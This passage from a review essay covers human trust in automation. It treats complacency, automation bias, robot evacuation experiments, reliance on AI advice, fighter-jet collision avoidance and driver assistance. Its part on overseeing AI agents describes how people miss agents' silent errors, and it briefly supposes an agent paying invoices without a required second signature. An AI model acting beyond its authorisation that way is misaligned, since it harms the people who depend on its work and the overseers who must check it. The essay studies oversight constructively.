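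*Adjust for Trust* (2025) appears to contradict this, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between users' trust and how often they switched to an AI's advice. But the researchers grouped interactions by the user's last trust rating and compared the groups' average switching rates, which removes nearly all the variation between individual decisions. In an invented example, users switch 41 per cent of the time when they rate their trust at 1 out of 10, and the rate rises by two percentage points with each step, to 59 per cent at 10. The correlation between the ten ratings and the ten switching rates is 1. If each rating is equally common, the correlation across single decisions is only 0.11. The smaller figure measures how well a rating predicts what a user will do next.

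The link between trust and reliance is loose partly because of the operator's circumstances. If every bridge inspector in a study is too busy to watch her drones, reliance varies too little for trust to predict it, and if only some are, their workload causes differences in reliance that are unrelated to trust. Time pressure can also weaken the link. An inspector who has two seconds to act on an obstacle warning may obey it because she cannot check it, whereas with a minute she might look at the picture first. And if the drone is out of radio range, she has to rely on it, however little she trusts it.

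A pilot's confidence in her own flying also matters, as self-confidence did in Lee and Moray's plant study. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes automation that is always present from automation that a person can switch on and off. Trust, the machine's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and the person's experience all affect how much people depend on automation that is always present. A small body of research suggests that the decision to switch on optional automation depends instead on trust and self-confidence together. Trust ratings should therefore predict behaviour best when operators can choose whether to use the automation and researchers also ask about self-confidence.

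People also use rating scales differently. Suppose one operator rates her trust in a controller at 6 out of 10 when it is working well, and another rates hers at 9. Each takes over when her own rating drops by two points. If the second operator's rating falls to 7 while the first's stays at 6, the second runs the plant by hand even though her rating is still higher. Changes in each operator's trust predict her behaviour perfectly, yet a comparison of the two would suggest that trust reduces reliance. This may explain why Muir and Moray's operators used the equipment they trusted, while studies that compare people find such a weak link between trust and reliance.

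In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, participants who knew more about AI reported less trust in the system's competence but scored higher on the study's measure of reliance, a yes-or-no decision. Trust in competence also predicted reliance (a standardised coefficient of 0.21), while emotional trust did not reliably predict it (0.11). The difference between the two coefficients is small enough to be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that emotional trust matters less than trust in competence.

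Some of the studies Yu pooled measured trust as an attitude, and others measured it as behaviour. The AI's performance correlated at 0.28 with attitudes and 0.14 with behaviour. Older people reported slightly less trust than younger people (−0.06) but behaved slightly more trustingly (0.13). Whether an AI or a human did the task was linked much more strongly to behaviour (0.47) than to attitudes (0.07), although Langer and colleagues' hiring task and Alarcon's laboratory game suggest the opposite. These comparisons are between different studies, and Yu's formal tests did not confirm that the type of measure caused the differences.

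Trust in AI also had a correlation of −0.38 with performance when performance was treated as an outcome of trust. People who trust an AI more might do worse if the AI in the experiment often gives bad advice, because they follow more of its mistakes. With an accurate AI, the correlation could be positive. Few studies examined the consequences of trust, and Yu had only one or two results for most consequences.

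In supervision, whether an operator keeps watching a machine matters more than whether she accepts its advice. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* describes findings on trust and attention as scarce. There is thus even less evidence that trust ratings predict whether an operator will watch the screen than that they predict whether she will take advice.

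### What the averages leave out

Most of the pooled studies are short and take place in simulations. Hancock and colleagues noted that researchers had measured trust in robots almost entirely by asking people once, after a single interaction. The averages therefore describe new users better than they describe people who have worked with the same system for years.

How important a factor appears also depends on which conditions the experimenter compares. An experiment that compares a drone that finds 95 per cent of cracks with one that finds 50 per cent will probably show a large effect of performance, while one that compares two slightly different voices will probably show a small effect of voice. This does not mean that performance matters more than voice in general, because the first experimenter made a much bigger change.

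Combining designs and measures creates further problems. Hancock and Schaefer reported correlations and experimental differences separately, but Yu converted them to one scale, so the overall figure of 0.24 for performance describes neither kind of study. The pooled trust scores came from behaviour and from several scales that measure different things despite their labels. Yu also had to exclude 67 articles, nearly two-fifths of those that met the other criteria, because they did not report a usable result.

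Neglecting feelings may distort the ranking most. Suppose performance and feelings each have a true correlation of 0.30 with trust. Thirty studies with 1,500 people in total measure performance, and one study with 40 people measures feelings. If every study finds exactly 0.30, the confidence interval for performance is 0.25 to 0.35, and for feelings it is −0.01 to 0.56. A reader who looks only for significant results would conclude that only performance shapes trust, although both are equally correlated with it.

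In Yu's results, emotion had a higher average correlation with trust than performance did (0.34 against 0.24), but the correlation for emotion was not statistically significant, and removing a single outlying study reduced it to 0.07. Miller and colleagues found a stronger correlation, −0.59, between anxiety and trust in a household robot, but their sample was 28 people. These data do not show whether feelings matter more than performance or hardly at all.

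A study that measures only performance may also mistake the effect of feelings for an effect of performance. Suppose a reliable drone puts its operator at ease, and she trusts it mainly because she feels at ease. If reliability and ease have a correlation of 0.5, and their separate effects on trust are 0.1 and 0.4, then the correlation between reliability and trust will be 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30. Two-thirds of that comes through her feelings. Making the drone more reliable could still raise her trust, but so could making an unreliable drone seem calm and friendly. To separate the two effects, experimenters would have to vary reliability and reassurance independently, as Gill and colleagues did with competence and care in fictional coworkers, and then record whether people checked the machine.

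## Experiments on overtrust and on ways to correct it

An operator decides whether to check a machine partly by how often she thinks it fails, and she seldom knows the true rate. If her estimate is too low, she can lose a great deal before she finds out. Experimenters have studied how people behave when they don't know how reliable a machine is, first with cockpit automation and later with robots, AI advisers and AI agents.

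### The cost of skipping a check

Suppose the operator who inspects bridges can check each of the drone's reports against its photographs. A check costs $5 in working time and always catches a failure. An uncaught failure costs $1,000. If the drone fails in a fraction p of its tasks, skipping the check costs an average of $1,000 × p per task. This is cheaper than checking only if p is below 0.005, or one failure in 200 tasks.

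Now suppose she believes the rate is 0.001 when it is 0.01. She skips the check and expects to lose 1 per task, but in fact she loses 10 on average. An operator who makes the opposite mistake keeps checking a drone that hardly ever fails:

| Actual failure rate | Rate she believes | What she does | Average cost per task | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | Skips the check | 10 | 5 |
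| 0.001 | 0.01 | Checks | 5 | 1 |

In this example, overtrust wastes an average of 5 per task and undertrust wastes 4. The undertrusting operator loses the same small amount every time and can see where her time went. The overtrusting operator usually loses nothing but occasionally loses 1,000.

Checking also limits the cost of undertrust, because an operator who checks everything loses at most 5 per task. Skipping checks has no such limit, and would cost 50 per task if the drone's failure rate rose to 0.05. But an operator who rejects the drone altogether loses the protection that checking gives. If she inspects the bridge by hand and makes a costly mistake in 2 tasks out of 100, she loses 20 per task, plus her time, to avoid a drone that might have cost her 1.

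Experience corrects overtrust slowly. If a drone fails on average once in 100 tasks, about 37 per cent of its operators would see no failures in their first 100 tasks (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). An operator would need to see about 600 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a drone fails less than once in 200 tasks, because a drone with that failure rate would have a less than 5 per cent chance of such a run. Even a drone that fails once in 1,000 tasks has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 600 without a failure.

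A clean run also means little if nobody would have noticed a failure, and a missed crack can take years to show.

The calculation also assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones. Six hundred daylight flights without a failure do not rule out a failure rate of 0.05 at dusk. They also provide little evidence about how the drone will perform with a new software version or in an action it has never tried.

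### Monitoring with other work to do

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people monitor an automated system less well when its reliability is constant than when it varies. Forty people worked on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. In some cases the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, at a low or high level. In others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

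After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. The constant condition included automation that consistently performed poorly, so a good record probably doesn't fully explain the effect. People may have stopped expecting anything to change.

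When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They could evidently see the failures, but they looked less often when they had two other tasks to do. That makes it harder to say whether they were complacent in the strict sense of monitoring too little. Someone with three tasks has to leave something unwatched, and the automated task is a sensible choice. As in the drone example, we can't decide how much monitoring would have been enough without knowing how serious a missed failure is and how important the other tasks are. If the problem is workload, as it was for the operator with three drones, lowering her trust might only make her tracking worse.

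*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, examines complacency together with automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the aid fails to report a problem and the person does nothing, as when an inspection drone misses a crack in a pier and the operator signs off the pier. In a commission error, the aid gives a wrong recommendation and the person follows it, as when the drone marks a shadow as a crack and the operator sends out a repair crew.

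Parasuraman and Manzey link both complacency and automation bias to attention. They found complacency in experts as well as novices when manual tasks competed with the automated one, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affected experts, novices and teams, and they concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. A second inspector might therefore add less safety than a manager expects, particularly if both inspectors start with the drone's report.

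### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot they had just seen perform badly. A person in a burning building may have only seconds to make that decision, whereas people in a cockpit simulation have many minutes to get used to the automation.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment in which 26 participants each followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which took an efficient route for half of the participants and a poor one for the rest. The poor route could include entering the wrong room and circling twice before reaching the right one. While participants completed a survey and read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway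 outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in by.

All 26 participants followed the robot. The researchers had expected those who had seen it perform badly to ignore it, but that group had only 13 people, according to Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that nobody in a group of 13 refused. The experiment shows that most people in this situation followed the robot, but not that everyone would.

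The researchers then tried worse failures with 16 more people. In one version, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, with six participants, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives totals for all 42 people: 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left through the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed it, so 11 of the 16 in the later versions must have too. The researchers explain in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that only errors during the emergency itself led anyone not to follow the robot.

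The main result is weaker evidence of overtrust than it first appears. The smoke was in the hallway participants had entered through, so heading for another exit was reasonable. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room might still be able to find the exits. Nobody faced the smoke without a robot, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have gone to the back exit anyway. The dark room is better evidence because the robot's advice looked bad at the time, but only six people received that advice.

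According to Georgia Tech, the researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Participants may also have guessed that they were in no danger, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment. Wagner reports that they gave the emergency low scores for realism, and that few noticed the exit sign because they were focused on the robot. Those who missed the sign were not weighing it against the robot's directions, but missing it is still a practical concern because a conspicuous robot could also draw attention away from a sign in a real fire.

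*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes an experiment in a virtual maze, where online participants chose before each of two rounds whether to use a robot guide. An efficient robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds, a circuitous one took up to 90, and a third kind went to a corner with no exit and stopped. Self-reported trust dropped by 53 per cent when the robot performed badly. People who reported trusting the robot were much more likely to choose it, with a correlation of 0.745.

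That correlation is far stronger than the weak link Patton and Wickens found between trust and dependence. This may be partly because Robinette and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had trusted the robot when they made their choice. Someone who had just turned the robot down would have found it odd to answer yes.

Several differences could explain why people abandoned the robot in the maze but followed it in the smoke. The maze participants could choose calmly before they set off. In the fire, the robot was already pointing the way, and refusing meant deciding on a different route at once. Even in the maze, though, some participants in a pilot study spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. A poor rating after a calm test is therefore weak evidence that people will reject the same robot in an emergency.

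### Accepting and rejecting AI advice

An AI adviser can give one person hundreds of recommendations, so researchers can count how often that person accepts incorrect advice and how often they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, calls the first over-reliance and the second under-reliance. Appropriate reliance requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A user who accepts everything from an accurate system may get good results, but the review counts this as mere compliance rather than appropriate reliance.

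Agreement with advice does not show that the advice had any influence, since the person may have reached the same answer unaided. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore measures acceptance only where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Where the data include no first answer, the paper compares people who received advice with people who did not. This comparison estimates how much advice changed the group's answers but does not show which people changed their minds.

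People can reject much of the advice they get and still be poor at telling correct advice from incorrect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right in 75 per cent of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5 per cent. The table shows these results per 100 recommendations.

| | Participants accepted | Participants overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 54.2 | 20.8 | 75 |
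| Incorrect advice | 15.3 | 9.7 | 25 |

Participants rejected 39 per cent of the incorrect advice (9.7 out of 25) and 28 per cent of the correct advice (20.8 out of 75), so they had only a limited ability to tell the two apart. They responded appropriately, by accepting correct advice or rejecting incorrect advice, in 63.9 per cent of trials. Accepting every recommendation would have raised this to 75 per cent.

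Thinking about advice can still be worthwhile despite the low score. If an uncaught error would do serious harm, the 9.7 incorrect recommendations that participants rejected may matter more than the 20.8 correct ones they lost. A total score can also hide whether people are judging the advice or just following it.

Undertrust is sometimes the more frequent error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from AI systems. They failed to benefit from correct AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped, and incorrect advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had been right at first. The two percentages have different bases, so they do not show how many wrong answers each error led to. Teams of middling skill were best at judging when to rely on the AI, while one strong team relied on it too little and one weak team relied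 on it too much.

Agreement had a larger effect. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team did not follow correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one in more than 10 per cent of cases. Agreement is good evidence if the advisers make unrelated mistakes, but much weaker evidence if two AI systems learned from similar data or if one of them agrees with the person for the wrong reason.

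### Checking what an agent has done

A person taking advice from an AI usually has one answer to accept or reject, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps before it reports back, and any of them may contain an error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Such agents often provide a trace, a list of their actions and stated reasons. When a long trace was broken up by summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

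Programmers can run an agent's code as well as read about it, but running it does not necessarily expose the error. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs, yet did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a silent defect, one with no visible symptom. They sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success in finding defects varied widely.

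The office manager with the unpaid invoices could make the same mistake. She might compare the totals, open several payments and see that the money arrived. She would look careful to anyone reading a record of her activity, but she would miss any invoices the agent had paid without a second signature, because she never checked for signatures.

*Looks Fine to Me* therefore separates how well people think they are overseeing an agent, what they do to oversee it, and whether their oversight works. The drone calculation assumed that a check always catches a failure. Suppose instead that it catches only half of them. At a failure rate of 0.01, checking then costs 5 plus an average of 5 in missed failures, the same as skipping. An operator who believes that her checks catch everything overtrusts her own supervision, even if her opinion of the agent is accurate.

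People use shortcuts because checking everything an agent does would remove much of the benefit of using it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review, describes users who take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. It also cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. These shortcuts have some basis, since code that fails its tests is worse than code that passes, but they work only if the agent's typical errors would show up in the plan or the tests.

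### Warnings, explanations, practice and prompts

An operator who becomes more suspicious of everything will miss fewer failures, but she will also waste more time checking correct work. A good remedy for overtrust makes her check more when the system is wrong and less when it is right.

Displaying the system's confidence could do this if the confidence is informative. Suppose the drone attempts 1,000 tasks, fails at 10 and marks 100 as uncertain, and the operator checks only those 100. If nine of the failures are among them, her checks cost 500 and the one failure she misses costs 1,000. The total is 1,500, compared with 5,000 for checking everything and 10,000 for checking nothing. If the marks are no better than chance, only about one failure will be among the 100, and the same policy will cost about 9,500.

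Desai's robot fits the first case, since its confidence display helped people divide control sensibly. Trust ratings did not change, so a study that measured only those would have missed the benefit. But a confidence display is least dependable in situations so unfamiliar that the system does not detect its own uncertainty, which is when the operator most needs the display.

Explanations have corrected overtrust less reliably. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared four versions of the same adviser. One gave only an overall recommendation, and the others added explanations, separate recommendations based on each kind of input, or both.

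| What participants saw | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|
| Overall recommendation | 61.8% |
| With separate recommendations for each input | 63.1% |
| With explanations | 63.9% |
| With both | 66.9% |

Scores improved because people accepted more of the AI's advice, which was usually right. They did not get better at telling right advice from wrong, so the same change in behaviour would have lowered their scores if the AI had usually been wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* therefore supports using explanations to reduce undertrust of a good adviser, but not to protect people against a bad recommendation.

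*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations also made people more likely to follow a guide robot in a virtual evacuation when a simulated crowd went a different way. This could save lives if the robot had detected a blocked exit that the crowd didn't know about, but it would endanger people if the robot was mistaken.

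People may judge an AI's explanation by the wrong features. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the features that predicted whether an AI was correct differed from those that led people to trust it. Longer or more polished explanations will not help users who focus on the wrong features.

An interface that shows an agent's assumptions gives the user something more specific to check. The last study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. Faster checks are useful because they give the operator reason to check systems she would otherwise have left alone. If a check costs 3 instead of 5, it becomes worthwhile at failure rates above 0.003. But the extra confidence is a risk, because users may feel they can stop looking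 sooner even though they are no more accurate.

Experiencing one kind of automation failure in training can make people less complacent about that kind, but does not necessarily make them less complacent about others. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced missed alarms, while others heard only that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms were less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they were no less complacent about the diagnoses and no less likely to follow a wrong one.

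This result is more hopeful than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias, but it applies only to omission errors. With 24 participants, Bahner and colleagues could have missed a modest effect on commission errors. The result makes sense if participants learned specifically that a silent alarm does not mean all is well. To teach them that a diagnosis can be wrong, the trainer would have to include wrong diagnoses. This works for known types of failure, but not for those nobody has anticipated.

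Training can also correct overtrust too far. If the drone fails once in 1,000 tasks at work but ten times in an afternoon of training, the operator may learn what a failure looks like but greatly overestimate how often one happens. The trainer would have to give the real rate separately. After a year without failures, the operator may also once again stop checking, since the steady conditions at work resemble the constant-reliability automation that Parasuraman and colleagues' participants monitored poorly.

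Prompts to check are meant to prevent this decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites an argument that chatbots discourage independent judgement by giving single, authoritative answers in an agreeable tone, which removes the friction that would make a user stop and think. Prompts restore some of that friction. But a prompt that makes the drone operator check a random tenth of her tasks would catch only a tenth of the failures, so it would cost the same 9,500 as the confidence display that was no better than chance. To do better, prompts have to appear where failures are more likely or more expensive.

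Prompts also have to direct users to the right evidence. A message that said only "please check" would have done little for the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, who were already running tests. The study argues that users need help recognising when their evidence cannot support the conclusion they are about to draw. For the office manager, that might mean a question about whether every paid invoice has two signatures. A system can only ask this if somebody already knows that signatures matter, so such prompts have the same weakness as training against unforeseen errors.

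*Beyond AI advice* proposes combining a person's answer with the AI's without first showing her the AI's advice. The AI therefore cannot persuade her to abandon a correct judgement, though the rule for combining the answers still has to give each the right weight. The researchers report that this independent aggregation makes the combined decisions more accurate. The method suits decisions with a definite answer, such as whether a photograph shows a crack. It is harder to apply to an agent's work, because the person would have to do all the same work independently, which would make the agent unnecessary.

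### Aiming for enough trust

Most of these remedies try to change how a person thinks about or responds to a system whose role stays fixed. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that a team should also be able to change the system's role. They call for "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task at hand throughout a mission, whereas much research concerns apologies and other ways to repair trust after a failure. The amount of trust a task requires can change even if the robot does nothing wrong.

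In the drone example, an operator who correctly believes that the failure rate is 0.001 can skip the checks when a failure costs 1,000. If the bridge then opens to traffic, raising the cost of a missed crack to 10,000, skipping the checks is worthwhile only below a failure rate of 0.0005. Her trust is as accurate as before, but it no longer justifies skipping them. An apology or a reassuring message would serve no purpose, because nothing has damaged her trust.

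Webb and Hunt describe three responses when people's trust in a robot no longer matches what the task requires. The team can raise trust, for example by explaining how the robot works. It can lower trust if the robot's abilities no longer suit the task. Or it can reduce the amount of trust the task requires by giving people more control, which Webb and Hunt call variable autonomy. The drone operator might fly the section above the traffic herself and leave the rest to the drone.

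Webb and Hunt's plan begins before the mission with a survey of the team's trust, training on what the robot can do and where it may fail, and rules for who takes control in which conditions. During the mission, the system would estimate trust from signs such as where people look and how closely their movements match the robot's. If a robot had to choose between surveying a building and helping a civilian to leave, a person would make the decision under these rules. Webb and Hunt think people should be responsible for such choices between values, however well the robot has worked so far.

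Unlike trust repair, the approach can be used before anything has failed, and it does not assume that more trust is better. Its main difficulty is deciding how much trust is enough. If commanders set the level by what the mission needs and then raise trust to meet it, they could lead the team to overtrust a robot that cannot do the job. The level has to depend on the robot's real failure rate as well as on the stakes, and a team in a new environment may not know that rate. Webb and Hunt offer an untested outline, and they acknowledge that a team assembled in an emergency may have no time for some of the steps.

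Variable autonomy also requires someone who can take control. The drone operator can do so with a button, but an evacuee who meets a guide robot in a smoky corridor can only follow it or walk away. Whoever runs the building's robots therefore has to make any change in the robot's role before the evacuee meets it.

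## Surveys and field studies of people who work with autonomous systems

People who work with autonomous systems may depend on the same machine for years, but researchers know much less about them than about participants in short experiments. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI study trust directly. More try to make the machine reliable or easier to understand. One exception is a study of a system that takes control of a fighter aircraft from its pilot.

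### A system that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, protects pilots from hitting the ground when they are disoriented or have lost consciousness under high acceleration. It compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force introduced it in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Engineers had worked on it since at least 1983. Slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describe "fierce resistance" from pilots.

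Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so its designers had to give them reasons to leave it on. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collisions last makes sense because the system cannot prevent any while it is off. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the crashes in the historical record. If pilots had the system off on half of the flights that would end in such a crash, it would prevent at most 49 per cent. A version that prevented only 90 per cent, but that nobody switched off, would save more lives.

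To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their own comfort. A recovery that begins after this point does not feel like interference, but it must begin before the last moment at which the aircraft's hardest pull-up would clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues call the time between the two points the "nuisance budget".

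Suppose pilots pull up 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They would regard an automatic recovery that starts 3 seconds before that moment as a false alarm, even if the aircraft is heading for a hill. They would accept one that starts 1 second before, but that leaves only a second of margin for errors in the map or the aircraft's position.

In interviews with 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that the system's ability to avoid false alarms contributed most to the pilots' trust. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests and the way it pulled up, which resembled what they would have done. Two chevrons on the head-up display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, which helped the pilots anticipate it. The test pilots had seen the system work many times, but most squadron pilots had not and at first had to rely on what others told them.

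### Three years with F-16 pilots

From 2015 to 2018, researchers visited F-16 bases to survey and interview squadron pilots. The table lists the sample sizes and the descriptions of trust reported by Lyons (2021) in *Trust Research in AFRL*.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
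| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and early errors made them uncertain about it. Some units flew with it turned off. Technical information about the errors helped reduce the uncertainty. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that pilots attributed faults to hardware problems, which can leave their trust in the idea behind the system intact.

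Pilots later practised with a related system that performs a recovery on command, so they could feel the manoeuvre without first endangering the aircraft.

A new kind of nuisance activation worried pilots in the second year, but their trust kept rising. By the third year they understood the problem, could predict when it would occur and had some control over it, and engineers were preparing a fix. Drivers studied by Kraus and colleagues also kept their trust through a malfunction when they knew its cause. Unwanted activations may similarly reduce pilots' trust less when pilots can predict them.

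*Trust in Automation Research* (Lyons, 2017) gives survey results for the first two years. The table shows how strongly each belief predicted trust with the others held constant.

| Belief | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs well | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| The pilot benefits from it | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Automated systems in general rarely make mistakes | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| The pilot understands how it works | 0.10 | 0.05 |
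| Its designers meant it to help the pilot | 0.06 | −0.05 |

Performance was the strongest predictor of trust in both years, but partly because the two were measured with similar statements, a problem that also affected Muir's question about dependability. One statement about performance was that Auto-GCAS is reliable, and one about trust was that the pilot can count on it to work when needed.

Lyons suggests that individual differences mattered less in the second year because pilots had become less uncertain. That would fit Lee and See's expectation that disposition matters less as people gain experience. But the coefficient for general beliefs about automation did not fall. It went from borderline significant to not significant, which is unsurprising with 42 fewer pilots in the second year. The coefficients for performance and benefits changed more, though chance could explain those changes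 in samples of this size.

The group of pilots also changed from year to year, so some of the rise in trust may come from differences between the pilots who took part rather than from pilots changing their minds. The researchers had visited 13 bases by the end of the second year, and only six of those visits were return visits. Lyons lists attrition among the difficulties of the research.

### Saves, stories and reputation

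Pilots rarely see Auto-GCAS save anyone. In May 2020 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reported that the system had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s and was on more than 600 aircraft, according to Defence Blog. If 600 aircraft had carried it since September 2014, that would be about one aircraft saved per 380 aircraft-years. A pilot who relied only on personal experience could fly a whole career without learning whether the system works in an emergency.

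Pilots who had never experienced an activation learned about the system from stories and videos. Lyons describes the rescue of a student pilot, which the aircraft recorded on video, as a tipping point in the second year. This was probably the rescue in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, which reports the release of cockpit footage from a foreign pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard. By the third year almost all pilots trusted the system, although about two-thirds had never experienced an activation. Even after years of flying with the system, much of their trust was what Hoff and Bashir call initial learned trust.

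People come to trust most machines through routine successes and lose that trust through memorable failures. With Auto-GCAS, the memorable events are successes, such as a jet pulling out of a dive on video. The video shows that the system can work, but not how often it would fail to act or would act needlessly. Lyons recommends that organisations share failures as well as successes so that pilots can judge the system better.

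Reputation could also have led pilots to switch the system off, because an activation may suggest that the pilot flew carelessly or that the software is oversensitive. But pilots reported that activations did not harm reputation, which Ho and colleagues had not expected. One explanation is that units treated activations as opportunities to learn. The Air Force's test pilots also had a good reputation among other pilots, who could trust the people behind the system before they had reason to trust the system itself.

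The main danger of overtrust in Auto-GCAS is riskier flying rather than poor monitoring, since an unconscious pilot cannot monitor anything. Lyons and colleagues warned in 2015 that pilots might fly lower or more aggressively because they expected the system to save them, and might use the chevrons to judge how low they could go. The system's designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they did before. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in strafing runs, which are low attacks on ground targets. It is unclear whether they flew these runs more safely or just lower.

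The surveys offer weak evidence for the second possibility. Pilots who trusted Auto-GCAS more were slightly more likely to agree, for example, that it allowed them to fly lower. The correlation was 0.14 in the first year and 0.18 in the second, and neither was statistically significant. The average, about 0.16, would be hard to attribute to chance if no pilot had answered in both years, but some may have. Pilots also have an obvious reason not to admit to flying recklessly.

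### Drivers who get used to assistance

Drivers may use automated cruise control with a foot over the brake and their eyes on the road, so use alone doesn't show how far they rely on it. Lyons told Giardina, in *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, that a driver who has the system and uses it "obviously" trusts it, but to measure reliance, researchers also need to see what drivers do with their attention. Naturalistic driving studies use cameras and sensors in people's cars to record glances, hand positions and other activities on everyday trips.

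Researchers need to compare these recordings carefully, because drivers choose when to switch assistance on. Suppose a driver looks away from the road 20 per cent of the time on quiet motorways and 10 per cent of the time in town, with or without assistance. She spends equal time on each, and has assistance on for 80 per cent of her motorway driving and 20 per cent of her town driving. She will look away 18 per cent of the time with assistance and 12 per cent without it, even though assistance has not changed her behaviour. To detect a real change, researchers would have to compare her glances on similar roads in her first week and, say, her tenth.

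Thirty people who were new to level 3 automation reported more trust in it after their first drive, in a Mercedes on a German motorway. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato and colleagues (2015) studied 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They drove a test car ten times on real roads, and both their trust and acceptance changed with experience.

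Experience does not necessarily teach drivers a system's limits. The AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models of ADAS Technology* tested drivers' understanding of driver assistance after six months of use. Their understanding and simulator performance both fell between those of two groups from an earlier study, one with a strong grasp of the technology and one with a weak grasp.

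In the six-month group, drivers who understood the system better did not respond reliably better to unusual situations in the simulator. The AAA Foundation attributes this to the small sample, which the COVID-19 pandemic had reduced. In the combined data from both studies, better understanding was associated with better performance.

Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. Thirty per cent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought that advertising overstated what the systems can do. A brake manufacturer paid for the survey. Because the results are specialists' beliefs about drivers, they are no substitute for recordings of drivers.

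### Coding agents that act without approval

Software agents leave a more complete record than cars do. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands for a programmer, who can require it to ask permission before it acts or let it proceed alone. Its supplier can count how often each user lets it proceed alone and compare new users with experienced ones.

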